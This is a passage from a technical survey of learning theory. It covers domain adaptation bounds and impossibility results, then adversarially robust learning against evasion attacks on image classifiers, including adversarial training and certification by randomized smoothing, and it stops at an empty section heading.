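Researchers study this question under the name "domain adaptation". In the usual setting, the learner has labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q, and it must label every input. Let err_P(h) and err_Q(h) be the error rates of a rule h on the two distributions. "Training error" here means err_P(h), the error on all of P and not just on the training sample.

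Without further assumptions, low training error does not guarantee low error on a different distribution. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, a and b. Every training example is a, with label 0, and every test input is b. The correct label of b could be 0 or 1, and the training data are the same either way. Whichever label the learner always predicts for b, it is always wrong in one of the two cases. Tossing a coin gives an error of 50% in both cases, and no learner can guarantee less, however many examples it has. If the test distribution Q gives b probability q instead of 1, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is q/2.

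Covariate shift holds in this example, since neither input changes its label, but nothing connects b to a. Theorists have tried to supply a connection by assuming either that P covers every input that Q does or that the concept class limits how differently a and b can be labelled.

### Reweighting the training data

If P gives some probability to every input that Q does, the learner can correct for the difference in proportions. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times as common x is at test time as in training. Importance weighting multiplies the error on each training example by this ratio. Under covariate shift, the weighted training error equals the test error:

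err_Q(h) = Σ Q(x)·[h errs on x] = Σ P(x)·w(x)·[h errs on x]

The last expression is an average over P, so labelled training examples are enough to estimate it once w is known.

Take a population with two groups whose proportions change while the inputs within each group stay the same.

| | Share of P | Share of Q | Error rate of h | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 90% | 30% | 2% | 1/3 |
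| Second group | 10% | 70% | 20% | 7 |

The training error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, and the test error is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%. Weighting the training errors gives 0.9 × 1/3 × 2% + 0.1 × 7 × 20%, which is also 14.6%.

The correction reduces precision, because most of the weight falls on a few examples. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². Out of 1,000 training examples, about 900 have weight 1/3 and 100 have weight 7. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,000, so the weighted sample gives about the same precision as 1,000²/5,000 = 200 examples drawn from Q.

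Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that when no weight exceeds B, the test error is at most B times the training error. In the example, B is 7 and the bound is 26.6%. If some rule in the class is perfect on P, enough training data can make the training error, and therefore the test error, as low as needed without weights or test inputs. Reaching a given test error takes about seven times as much data as reaching the same error on P. But if the best rule still errs on 15% of P, the bound is above 100% and useless. Weighting can also matter most in this case, because a learner that can't avoid errors should make them on inputs that are rare in Q.

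### A bound that depends on the concept class

Density ratios are often infinite in practice. A new scanner may produce pixel values that never occurred in training, even though they hardly affect any rule in the class. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, therefore compare P and Q only on sets of inputs where two rules in the class H disagree. Their divergence is

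d(P, Q) = 2 × max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|,

where the maximum is over all pairs of rules h and h′ in H, and P(h ≠ h′) is the probability that the two rules give different labels to a random input from P. (For infinite classes, the maximum is a supremum.)

The bound also needs a rule that suits both distributions. Let h* be the rule in H with the lowest total error on P and Q, and let λ = err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*). Then every rule h in H satisfies

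err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

The proof applies the triangle inequality twice:

1. If h errs on a test input, then either h* errs on it too or the two rules disagree. So err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*).
2. Both rules are in H, so their rates of disagreement on P and Q differ by at most half the divergence. So Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + ½d(P, Q).
3. If h and h* disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong. So P(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*).
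4. Substituting the third line into the second, and the second into the first, leaves err_P(h), half the divergence, and the two errors of h*, which add up to λ.

The learner can estimate the divergence without any labels from Q. It marks training inputs 0 and test inputs 1, then looks for the pair of rules whose disagreements best separate the two. If the best separator has an average error of e, half the divergence is 1 − 2e, which is 0 when the separator does no better than guessing and 1 when it is perfect. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this estimate needs few samples but, in general, exponential computing time, even for halfspaces.

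The bound is often loose. In the two-group example, if two rules in H disagree exactly on the second group, half the divergence is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The bound on test error is then at least 63.8% for a rule whose actual test error is 14.6%. The theorem adds a further term when the divergence is estimated from samples. For halfspaces in the plane, at 95% confidence, this term is about 32 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, and about 4 with a million from each. The bound is more useful for identifying what adaptation depends on than for certifying a particular classifier.

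### Discrepancy

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the idea to tasks such as predicting a number, where errors have sizes. For a loss function L, they define the discrepancy between P and Q as

disc(P, Q) = max |L_P(h, h′) − L_Q(h, h′)|,

where L_P(h, h′) is the average loss on P when h′ supplies the "correct" answers for h. For classification errors, the discrepancy is exactly half the divergence above.

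Their bound replaces the compromise rule h* with two rules: h_P, the best in the class on P, and h_Q, the best on Q. For classification, it follows in three steps:

1. err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h_Q) + Q(h ≠ h_Q), by the triangle inequality.
2. Q(h ≠ h_Q) ≤ P(h ≠ h_Q) + disc(P, Q), by the definition of discrepancy.
3. P(h ≠ h_Q) ≤ P(h ≠ h_P) + P(h_P ≠ h_Q), by the triangle inequality again.

Together these give err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h_Q) + P(h ≠ h_P) + disc(P, Q) + P(h_P ≠ h_Q).

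Suppose the learner finds a rule that has the lowest error on both distributions, 10% on each. The bound from Mansour and colleagues is then 10% plus the discrepancy. The earlier bound is 30% plus the discrepancy, because it counts the same unavoidable error three times. Neither bound is better in every case. If the correct rule is in the class and is the same for P and Q, both bounds reduce to err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + disc(P, Q). In *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos illustrates this version with two hospitals, one that has recorded treatment outcomes and another that has only patient records.

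Discrepancy also gives a way to weight training examples without estimating a density ratio. Mansour and colleagues choose the weights that minimize the discrepancy between the weighted training sample and the test sample. For cut-offs on a line, each training point's weight is the share of test points that lie between it and the next training point. Suppose the training points are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and that two of ten test points lie in the first gap, five in the second and three beyond 0.8. The weights are then 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The discrepancy is still 0.5, and no weighting can lower it, because half of the test points lie between 0.4 and 0.8, where there are no training points.

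### The term that needs test labels

Both bounds contain a term that the learner cannot determine from unlabelled data. In the two-point example, let the class consist of two rules, "always 0" and "always 1". They disagree on every input, so they disagree equally often on P and on Q, and the divergence is zero. If the correct label of b is 0, then "always 0" is perfect and λ is 0. If the correct label is 1, each rule is wrong on exactly one of the two distributions and λ is 1. The learner's data are identical in both cases, so the learner cannot use them to determine whether λ is 0 or 1.

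A richer class does not solve the problem, because it moves the uncertainty from λ to the divergence. If the class contains all four ways of labelling a and b, some rule is always perfect, so λ is 0. But two of the rules agree on a and disagree on b, which raises half the divergence to its maximum of 1.

One popular family of methods is designed to shrink the divergence directly. These methods train a network to convert inputs into internal features that have the same distribution under P and Q, and to classify the training examples from those features. One version, the domain-adversarial neural network, trains a second network to predict which distribution each input came from, and adjusts the features until that network can't. These methods reduce the first two terms of the bound, but they can increase λ undetected.

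Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which matching the feature distributions fails as badly as possible. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and test inputs between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere, so a classifier that predicts 1 on that interval is perfect on both. The feature is x + 1 for a training input x and x − 1 for a test input x, so both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But label 1 belongs to the upper half of the features on the training distribution P and to the lower half on the test distribution Q. Any classifier that uses this feature is therefore right on one distribution and wrong on the other for each feature value. Its two error rates add up to 100%, so if it is perfect on P, it gets every test input wrong.

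Matching the feature distributions must also cause errors whenever the labels differ in frequency. Suppose 5% of patients are sick in P and 40% in Q. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier predicts "sick" at the same rate in both. The error rate in each distribution is at least the gap between that rate and the true share of sick patients, so the two error rates add up to at least 35 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfectly matched features, though in this case it gives only about 7 points.

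They also trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three digit-image datasets whose digit frequencies differ. Test accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. That fits the theory, although the datasets also differ in other ways. A developer without test labels would not see the decline and would have no obvious point at which to stop training.

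### What covariate shift cannot replace

ERM succeeds if the divergence and λ are both small, but developers cannot check λ. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift, an assumption that often seems plausible, cannot replace either condition. If either is missing, then for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling consistent with covariate shift that gives the learner a test error of at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%.

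An example with 2,000 points on a line shows why λ is needed. P is uniform over the odd-numbered points, which are all labelled 0, and Q is uniform over the even-numbered points. The concept class consists of cut-offs, so any two rules disagree on an interval. An interval's probability under P differs from its probability under Q by at most 1/1,000, so the divergence is tiny. Yet P and Q share no points, so the even-numbered points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1 without violating covariate shift. As in the two-point example, the learner can't tell from the training data which labelling is correct.

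The other theorem combines this trick with a case in which importance weighting can either greatly reduce test error or greatly increase it. Training inputs lie between 0 and 1. Their labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All test inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, in the gaps between training inputs. ERM chooses a cut-off of 0.7 (predicting 1 below and 0 above), which errs on 10% of P. Weighting the data towards Q moves the cut-off to 1.

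| Correct label of the test inputs | Test error of ERM | Test error with weighting | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.1 |

Again the data are the same in both rows, and narrowing the last two stretches makes λ as small as one likes.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that interleaved points are common. When the set of possible inputs is much larger than the training and test samples, the same input rarely appears in both samples, so almost any labels are consistent with covariate shift. Two photographs, for example, are almost never identical in every pixel. The theorems rule out a guarantee of success, but a learner can still succeed. They are compatible with the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers, because real labels are not chosen to make the learner fail.

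The difficulty can remain even when P and Q overlap. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assume covariate shift, a density ratio of at most 2 at every point, and a known class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect rule for Q. Even then, for some such class, any learner needs at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N) samples, labelled and unlabelled combined, to reach error ε with failure probability δ, where N is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, N is 2^100. With ε and δ both 0.1, the learner needs almost 900 trillion samples. The same square root appears in the birthday problem, where repeats among N equally likely values become common only after about √N draws.

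The class fits Q but need not fit P, so the learner must find out which training examples are relevant to Q, which can require a huge sample. If the class instead contains a perfect rule for P, the simple bound with factor B applies and an ordinary-sized sample is enough. Ben-David and Urner also describe cases in which nearly all of the huge sample can be unlabelled test inputs, while the number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

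An assumption about the labels can help more than an assumption about the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. Ben-David presents a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each test input the label of the closest training example. The guarantee holds under covariate shift if nearby inputs usually have the same label and P is not too sparse in any region where Q is dense. The learner needs no test inputs in advance. But in D dimensions, the part of the error that shrinks with more data is proportional to m^(−1/(D+1)), where m is the number of training examples. Halving that part in 10 dimensions takes about 2,000 times as much data.

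*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies average error instead of the worst case. It starts from a probability distribution over the possible combinations of P, Q and correct rule. The best learner weights each rule that fits the training data by its probability given both samples, and picks the label with the higher total weight. The remaining uncertainty about the test labels gives a lower bound on any learner's average error. In the two-point example, if a and b have the same label with 90% probability, the best learner predicts 0 for b and is wrong 10% of the time on average. This is far more informative than "at least 50%", but it depends on the 90% figure, which cannot be checked from training data.

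### How much test labels are worth

A few labels from Q can remove the ambiguity. One simple way to use them is to minimise α times the error on the labelled test examples plus 1 − α times the error on the training examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove that this weighted error differs from the test error by at most (1 − α)(½d(P, Q) + λ) for any rule. A larger α therefore reduces this difference but relies more on the small sample from Q. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate values of α did better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

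Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, work out how many test labels a training label is worth. They mainly consider the case where the same rule is best on both distributions. A rule's excess error is its error minus that of the best rule in the class. They call ρ a transfer exponent from P to Q if, for some constant C, every rule h in the class satisfies

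C × (excess error on P) ≥ (excess error on Q)^ρ.

When ρ = 1, the excess error on Q is at most proportional to the excess error on P. When ρ = 2 and C = 1, an excess error of 1% on P allows an excess error of up to 10% on Q.

Cut-offs again give a simple case. Suppose the correct cut-off is 0, and a share t of Q's inputs lies between 0 and t, but only a share t² of P's. P then has few examples close to the boundary, where they would help most. A cut-off misplaced at 0.1 misclassifies 1% of P's inputs and 10% of Q's, so ρ = 2. Transfer from Q to P is easy, since an error of 10% on Q becomes 1% on P. Discrepancy is the same in both directions, so it does not capture this difference.

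The bound can also be far too high. Suppose training inputs (P) are spread evenly between 0 and 2, test inputs (Q) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct cut-off is 0.5. Half of P's inputs fall where Q has none, so the discrepancy is 0.5 and the bound never drops below 50%. But any cut-off's error on Q is at most twice its error on P, so training on data from P leads to a low test error almost as fast as training on data from Q. Data from P can even work better, for instance when P is concentrated near the boundary or has less noisy labels.

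If the two distributions are equally noisy, n_P training labels are worth about n_P^(1/ρ) test labels, as *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) summarises the result. For ρ = 2, 10,000 training labels are worth about 100 test labels, and for ρ = 3, about 22. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Combining the two datasets therefore brings little benefit over using the better one alone, because their combined value, measured in test labels, is at most twice that of the better one.

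The learner does not normally know ρ, so it cannot tell which dataset is better. It could compare two finished classifiers on held-out test labels, but the comparison has an error of about 1/√n_Q, where n_Q is the number of test labels. Hanneke and Kpotufe's algorithm avoids this loss. It keeps every rule whose error on the labelled test examples is close enough to the lowest that chance could explain the gap, then picks the one with the fewest errors on the training examples. Informative training data therefore determine the final choice, and misleading data can still only lead the algorithm to a rule that does well on Q.

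A related procedure decides which labels to buy when training and test labels have different prices. It doubles its spending on both in each round and stops as soon as either dataset is sufficient. The training labels are sufficient if the rules that still fit them nearly agree on a large set of unlabelled test inputs, because the remaining uncertainty then hardly affects performance on Q. If the same rule is best on both distributions, the total cost is within a logarithmic factor of the cost of the cheaper sufficient dataset. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures, which involve searches over the whole concept class, as theoretical.

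When the best rule for P is not the best for Q, more training labels eventually stop helping. *Help Me Help You* (2024) proves this for linear regression with k coefficients and noise variance σ². If the best rule for P may have an excess error of up to ε₀ on Q, no learner with n_Q test labels can guarantee an expected excess error on Q below a constant times the smaller of kσ²/n_Q and ε₀, however many training labels it has. With 10 coefficients, a variance of 1 and ε₀ = 0.05, this limit starts to fall only after about 200 test labels.

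These results also assume that the concept class is fixed in advance, whereas developers usually try several. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) finds that training data can still help greatly when the learner must also choose the class. In some situations, however, no procedure can match a learner that knows how P and Q are related, and the gap in performance can be arbitrarily large.

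## What can be guaranteed against small changes to each input?

An attacker, unlike a natural shift, can tailor each change to the classifier. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, reproduces a well-known example from 2013 in which a network labels a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich after a slight change to the pixels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of such attacks, cuts the accuracy of nearly all image classifiers without special training to below 10%.

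Tiny changes can have this effect because images have so many pixels. For a halfspace over 150,000 pixel values in which every weight is 1 or −1, random changes of 0.01 to every value mostly cancel out and shift the weighted sum by about 4. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to that pixel value's weight, the sum shifts by 1,500.

### Two definitions of a robust error

The robust risk of a rule h is the probability, for a random (x, y) from P, that some z in the perturbation set U(x) has h(z) ≠ y. If U(x) contains only x, this is the ordinary error rate. A learner robustly learns a concept class if, for every P, its robust risk is within ε of the lowest in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs may depend on ε and δ but not on P. This is called robust PAC (probably approximately correct) learning.

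This definition compares the prediction at z with the label of the original input x. Gourdeau calls it "constant-in-the-ball", because a rule passes only if it gives the correct label of x everywhere in U(x). The alternative, "exact-in-the-ball", compares the prediction at z with the correct label of z.

Constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball errors can disagree near a boundary. Suppose inputs below 0.7 have label 1, the rest have label 0, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.05. At x = 0.68, the correct rule makes a constant-in-the-ball error because it gives label 0 at 0.72, but it makes no exact-in-the-ball error anywhere. A rule with its cut-off at 0.75 gives label 1 throughout the ball around 0.68, so it makes no constant-in-the-ball error there, but it makes an exact-in-the-ball error because the correct label at 0.72 is 0.

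The definitions agree if the correct label never changes within a perturbation set. Gourdeau considers this plausible for photographs of boats and dogs but not always for handwritten digits, since a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. Most of the literature uses the constant-in-the-ball definition, which is also what "robust risk" means here.

### Why the best rule in the class can fail

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, for any choice of perturbation sets. But the learner may have to be improper, meaning it can return a rule from outside the class. For some classes of VC dimension 1, every proper learner fails, including robust ERM.

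A small version of their construction, with 30 inputs, shows why. The inputs all have label 1, and their perturbation sets do not overlap. Each rule in the class gives label 1 everywhere except at ten hidden points, each in the perturbation set of a different input. There is one rule for each choice of ten inputs, about 30 million in all, and no two rules share a hidden point. The VC dimension is 1 because two hidden points of the same rule always get the same label, and two hidden points of different rules never both get label 0.

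An attacker can defeat each rule on exactly ten inputs. Let P be uniform over the 20 inputs on which one rule is safe, and give the learner ten different examples from P. The learner cannot tell which ten of the 20 unseen inputs also belong to P. A proper learner must pick a rule that fails on ten inputs. Even if that rule is safe on the whole sample, an average of five of the inputs it fails on will belong to P, so its robust risk will average 25%. More examples would solve this small version, but Montasser and colleagues combine versions of every size into one class, still of VC dimension 1, on which no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

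A majority vote of any three different rules solves the problem. No two rules share a hidden point, so at most one of the three is wrong at any point, and the vote gives label 1 everywhere.

### The sample compression argument

The 2019 proof constructs such a vote for any class of finite VC dimension, using sample compression. If k of the m training examples are enough to reconstruct the final rule, and the rule makes no robust error on any of the m, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust risk is at most about (k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k). This holds because the other m − k examples act as fresh test data for any fixed choice of k examples, and there are at most m^k choices to allow for. With k = 20, m = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the bound is 1.9%.

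In the realizable setting, where some rule in the class has zero robust risk, the construction goes as follows:

1. Run robust ERM on every small group of training examples, where the group size is proportional to the VC dimension d. This produces a finite pool of rules.
2. Add every altered version of every training input, with the original's label. This may be an infinite set, but if every rule in the pool treats two versions alike, one of them is enough. A finite set remains.
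3. However one weights this finite set, some rule in the pool errs on less than a third of the weight. Ordinary learning theory supplies a small group of altered versions such that any rule in the class that is right on all of them is right on more than two thirds of the weight. Robust ERM on their originals yields such a rule.
4. Apply boosting, which repeatedly raises the weight of the versions that the chosen rules get wrong and then picks another rule. Eventually at least 5/9 of the chosen rules are right on every altered version, so their majority vote makes no robust error on the training set.
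5. Keep a random selection of the voters. A number proportional to the dual VC dimension d* is enough to preserve the majority everywhere. Each voter came from about d examples, so about d × d* examples reconstruct the vote.

The dual VC dimension, d*, reverses the roles of rules and inputs. It is the largest number of rules for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. For halfspaces it is about d, but for some classes it reaches 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d is 10. The 2019 bound of roughly d × d*/ε examples could therefore be exponential in d. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as potentially exponential in d. It studies a common relaxation, in which the learner is compared only with the best rule for a slightly larger perturbation set.

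### Robustness without extra examples

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed the exponential factor with a much simpler algorithm. The learner draws many random samples from its own training data, runs robust ERM on each, and takes a majority vote. In the realizable setting, a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, just as in ordinary learning. Small changes to almost any input may fool a single robust ERM rule, but rules trained on different samples tend to be fooled by different changes. An attacker can defeat the vote only by finding one altered input that fools at least half of the rules.

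Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same bound and also matched ordinary learning in the agnostic setting. Their realizable proof uses a vote over all subsets of the training data and works by counting:

1. Leave out one training example (x, y), and suppose that the vote over subsets of the rest is wrong at some z in U(x). At least half of the rules trained without the example err at z, and rules trained with it never do. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce rules that err at z.
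2. Suppose this happens for q of the m examples. At least a sixteenth of all subsets then produce rules that err at q/5 or more of the q altered inputs.
3. With VC dimension d, there are at most (eq/d)^d possible patterns of errors on these inputs (when q is at least d). Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
4. Each subset behind that pattern must omit every example on which the pattern has an error. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so. Combining the two gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d, which is impossible if q exceeds 60d.

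The expected robust risk is therefore at most about 60d/m, whatever the perturbation sets.

Robust learning still takes more computation than ordinary learning. Montasser proves that a learner that can use the class only through robust ERM needs about d* runs in the worst case. With fewer than d* runs, its robust risk on some problems exceeds 20% with probability at least a third, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, a majority vote over three ERM rules is enough. Each run of robust ERM can also take a lot of computation, because it has to search the perturbation sets.

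### Which classes are robustly learnable

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If U(x) contains every possible input, only a constant rule can have a robust risk below 100%. In the realizable setting, the learner can then choose the right constant from one example, even if the class contains every possible rule and has infinite VC dimension.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, defined a dimension that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable. It is based on a graph whose points are all the datasets of a given size that some rule in the class labels robustly. A line connects two datasets if they differ in one example, the two differing examples have opposite labels, and their perturbation sets overlap. An attacker could then present the same altered input in both cases, and any label the learner gives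 would be wrong in one of them. A learner corresponds to a choice of direction for every line, which determines the dataset on which it errs, and a good learner avoids making too many errors on any one dataset. The number of examples needed is proportional to the dimension divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser's 2026 result implies that the dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension.

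The 2022 paper also shows that knowing the perturbation sets of the training inputs may not be enough. In its example, inputs come in threes: one that every rule labels 1, one that every rule labels 0, and one that rules may label either way. For each triple, a coin toss decides which of the first two inputs an attacker can turn into the third. The training data reveal only the outcomes for the inputs they contain, so a learner with no other information keeps failing on new inputs. A learner that knows the perturbation set of every input needs no training examples. The class of rules in this example has infinite VC dimension. When the VC dimension is finite, the vote over robust ERM rules succeeds using only the perturbation sets of the training inputs.

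### The cost in data and accuracy

On some distributions, robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, even when the bounds for the worst distribution match. In an example from Schmidt and colleagues (2018), summarised by Montasser and colleagues, the two labels correspond to two Gaussian clouds in n dimensions. Ordinary learning takes a constant number of examples, while robust learning takes at least about √n/log n.

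Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, each with mean +1 or −1 according to the label and standard deviation 5. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights of a halfspace. Training on one example gives more than 99.9% accuracy, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel out on a new input. But an attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.5 can exploit all of those errors at once, which reduces accuracy to near zero. With ten examples, the weights are precise enough to keep accuracy above 99% under the same attack.

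This is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri's result. Halfspaces in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so on the worst distribution even ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to that. The two clouds are an unusually easy problem, and requiring robustness makes it less easy.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) describes a case in which more data cannot remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose one strong feature, +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each have mean +0.03 or −0.03, according to the label, and standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features gives 99.9% accuracy. However, an attacker who can move each feature by 0.06 can reverse the signs of the weak features' means, so that their average indicates the wrong label. The paper's theorem implies that any rule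 with 99.9% ordinary accuracy is at most about 2% accurate under such attacks. A rule that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without them.

Researchers disagree about how far this trade-off applies to real tasks. It is unavoidable in this example because no rule is both highly accurate and robust. In the realizable setting such a rule exists by assumption, so any loss of accuracy must come from limited data, the choice of hypothesis class or the training method. The trade-off also depends on how robustness is defined. In the cut-off example, the correct rule counts as wrong at 0.68 only under the constant-in-the-ball definition. If the categories in real photographs are well separated, as Gourdeau suggests for CIFAR-10, accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle.

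### When no distribution-free guarantee is possible

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, Gourdeau proves that no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit of the input. Take two rules that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. If we start from an input where they agree and flip one bit at a time until we reach one where they disagree, some flip must change an input x where they agree into an input z where they disagree. Suppose the data distribution produces only x. The training data are then the same whichever rule is correct, so the learner has to guess the label of z. If it guesses wrong, its robust risk is 100%. This does not contradict the positive theorems, because they use the constant-in-the-ball definition, under which the correct answer at z is the label of x.

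Guarantees are possible for restricted distributions, but they can require many training examples. Gourdeau studies monotone conjunctions, rules such as "bits 3, 7 and 9 are all 1", on uniformly random strings of n bits. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 2^ρ, where ρ is the number of bits that the attacker can flip. This is because a conjunction of 2ρ bits is true for only one in 2^(2ρ) inputs, so a moderate sample will probably contain no positive example. Yet at least half of all inputs already have ρ or more of those bits set to 1, and the attacker can flip the rest to make the conjunction true.

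If ρ, the number of bits the attacker can flip, is at most proportional to log n, monotone conjunctions are robustly learnable from a polynomial number of examples under the uniform distribution and others in which nearby inputs have similar probabilities. If the attacker can flip more bits, the learner still needs an exponential amount of data, even when it can ask for the labels of inputs near its training examples. A stronger kind of question does help, in which the learner asks whether its rule is correct throughout the region the attacker can reach and receives a counterexample if it is not. If the learner can ask only about a smaller region, distribution-free learning is again impossible for a wide range of classes.

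### Adversarial training

In practice, the most successful defence is adversarial training. It treats learning as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over training examples of max L(h_θ(z), y),

where the maximum is over all z in U(x), θ stands for the network's weights, and the loss L is a smooth measure of error. Neither part has an exact solution for a large network, so training alternates between approximations of the two:

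1. Start at a training image, or at a random point in its perturbation set, and calculate how the loss would change with each pixel.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, bring any pixel that has moved too far back to the limit, and repeat.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

Training against a weak attack can produce a false sense of security. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, which lets each colour value move by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A network trained with the simplest one-step attack scored 84.9% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack. Scores also depend on the attack used for testing. A network trained with the paper's own method scored 51.3% under a 50-step attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack. Each score is an upper limit on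 true robust accuracy, since a better attack may exist. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, therefore also accepts results from attacks designed against a particular model.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each benchmark. The last column averages over all robust models for which the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture is known.

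| Benchmark | Largest change allowed | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Average loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per colour value | 75.1 | 44.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

These were still the leading results in July 2026, although the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. At least some of the accuracy loss seems avoidable, since the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, with the same limit on changes. But Bunzel's ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, so a comparison with the best modern training might show a larger loss.

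Robust accuracy also tends to be much lower on new images than on training images. Hanneke and Shaeiri point to robust overfitting, where further adversarial training keeps reducing the robust loss on the training set but makes robust accuracy on new data worse. The theoretical failure of robust ERM may explain this, but that failure relies on specially constructed classes. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote over networks trained on random subsets of the training data would help.

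### Certification by randomized smoothing

A certificate rules out every attack within a given distance, including attacks not yet invented. Randomized smoothing, as developed by Cohen and colleagues (2019), can provide one for almost any classifier f. To classify x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, records the label f gives, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

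Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label under the noise, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input within Euclidean distance

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function, as before. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

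The formula comes from the worst possible f, which is a halfspace. Moving the input a distance r straight towards the halfspace's boundary lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by the same amount, and no other f can make these values change faster. In the example, the leading label still has a probability of at least 91% after a move of 0.5, and the two labels can't become equally likely until the input has moved 1.16.

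Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius is still only about 1.9. A larger σ increases the radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the images harder for f to classify.

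A Euclidean radius offers little protection if the attacker can change every pixel. An ImageNet picture in the usual format has 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 4/255 moves the picture a distance of about 6.1. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 1.16 covers changes of less than 1/255 per value. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly with at least a stated radius, is therefore not comparable with most of the AutoAttack scores above. RobustBench concentrates on measured robustness. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that provable defences have historically been hard to scale to large networks and datasets such as ImageNet.

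### Attacks outside the ball

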